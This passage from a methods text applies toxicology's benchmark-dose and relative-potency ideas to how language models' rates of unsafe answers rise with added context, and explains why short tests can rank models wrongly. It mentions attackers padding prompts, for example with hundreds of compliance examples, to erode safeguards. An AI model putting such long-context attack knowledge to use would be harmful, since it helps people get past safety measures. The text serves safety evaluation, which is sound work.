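One objection to these methods is that people who want harmful answers choose both the dose and the kind of text. They will not stay below a recommended length, and a benchmark dose for filler is weak evidence of the risk they pose. The short framings that Saebo and colleagues tested would fit within any practical limit on length.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse because even a low failure rate can add up, as it does over the turns of a long conversation.

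The limit is meant for ordinary use. Food-safety limits similarly protect people who mean no harm, though they don't stop poisoners. A distressed user who has been talking to a chatbot for hours, or an employee whose agent reads long documents, isn't searching for the most dangerous context. An average over typical contexts is therefore a reasonable estimate of their risk, as long as the test contexts resemble theirs.

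That reply is sound only if nobody presents the limit as protection against attack. For deliberate misuse, the more relevant number is the highest unsafe rate found across all the kinds of text tested and all the doses the product allows. This is a minimum estimate of the risk, because an attacker may find something the testers didn't try. A cap on length can still help against attacks that need a large dose, such as hundreds of compliance examples.

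### Comparing models by their benchmark doses

If one model has a benchmark dose of 57,000 tokens and another has one of 28,400, the second reaches the same extra risk with about half as much text. Toxicologists call the ratio of two such doses relative potency, and use it to rank chemicals or to convert a dose of one into an equivalent dose of another. EPA guidance recommends using central estimates for these comparisons and lower limits only for setting safe levels. The lower limit (BMDL) depends on the size of the study, so a company that tested its model on more requests would get a higher BMDL even if the model were no safer.

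A single ratio describes the whole comparison only if the curves are parallel, meaning they have the same shape on a logarithmic scale and differ only by a shift left or right. *Relative potency in nonsimilar dose–response curves* (Ritz, Cedergreen and colleagues, 2006) shows for weedkillers that when the curves are not parallel, the ratio depends on the size of the effect. The table compares the model from the worked example (A) with an invented model (B) that has a steeper log-logistic curve.

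| Extra risk | Model A, slope 1 | Model B, slope 3 | B's dose divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,600 tokens | 26,000 tokens | 10 |
| 10% | 28,400 tokens | 57,000 tokens | 2 |
| 50% | 256,000 tokens | 118,000 tokens | 0.5 |

B takes 10 times as much text as A to reach 1% extra risk, but only half as much to reach 50%. The curves cross at about 80,000 tokens. A company that limits documents to 20,000 tokens should prefer B, and one that allows 128,000 may prefer A. Reporting the benchmark dose for both 1% and 10% extra risk would at least show that the slopes differ.

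The same caution applies to comparing kinds of text within one model. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the relative influence of length and content varied between models, so a conversion rate between filler and relevant documents that works for one model may be wrong for another. Similarly, chemical potency ratios can change with the dose, the species and the effect measured, according to Widjaja-van den Ende's *Factors influencing chemical relative potency in mixture toxicity risk assessment*.

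### Why a short test can rank models wrongly

Extra risk leaves out the background rate, so even when two models' curves are parallel, the model with the lower total rate of unsafe answers can change as context grows. Suppose a third model, C, gives unsafe answers to 4% of requests with no added text and 8% with 128,000 tokens, while model A goes from 1% to about 34% over the same range. C would look four times as dangerous as A in a short test, but if both curves have a slope of 1, C is the safer model beyond about 9,000 tokens.

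Such reversals do happen. In retrieval tests by An and colleagues, Gemma-7B was less safe than Llama-3-8B without documents but safer with harmless ones. When Hadeliya and colleagues added padding, refusals rose in one agent and fell in another. Ranking models by benchmark dose alone can also mislead. A model that gives unsafe answers to 30% of requests at every length has no benchmark dose within the tested range, so such a ranking would put it first.

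A fair comparison therefore needs both the benchmark doses and the unsafe rate at every dose, including zero. The models should receive the same requests and the same added text in the same positions, with the amount of added text measured in characters. The tester should use the same judge for every model, check the judge's accuracy on each model's answers, and report each model's scores on matched benign tasks.

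Some models may not reach the chosen extra risk at any dose tested. Model C's extra risk is only about 4% at 128,000 tokens, so its benchmark dose is above 128,000 tokens and at least 4.5 times model A's. Extending C's curve would give a ratio of 11.5, but that assumes the curve keeps its shape well past the last measurement.

The ratio also needs a confidence interval. Suppose two models have benchmark doses that differ by a factor of 2, each with a standard error of 0.17 on the logarithmic scale, as in the worked example. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.25 to 3.2. If the answers are clustered with a design effect of 3, the interval widens to about 0.9 to 4.5, and the tester can't be confident which model has the higher benchmark dose. Giving both models the same requests and bootstrapping the ratio itself often narrows the interval, because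 unusually easy or hard requests tend to shift both benchmark doses in the same direction.
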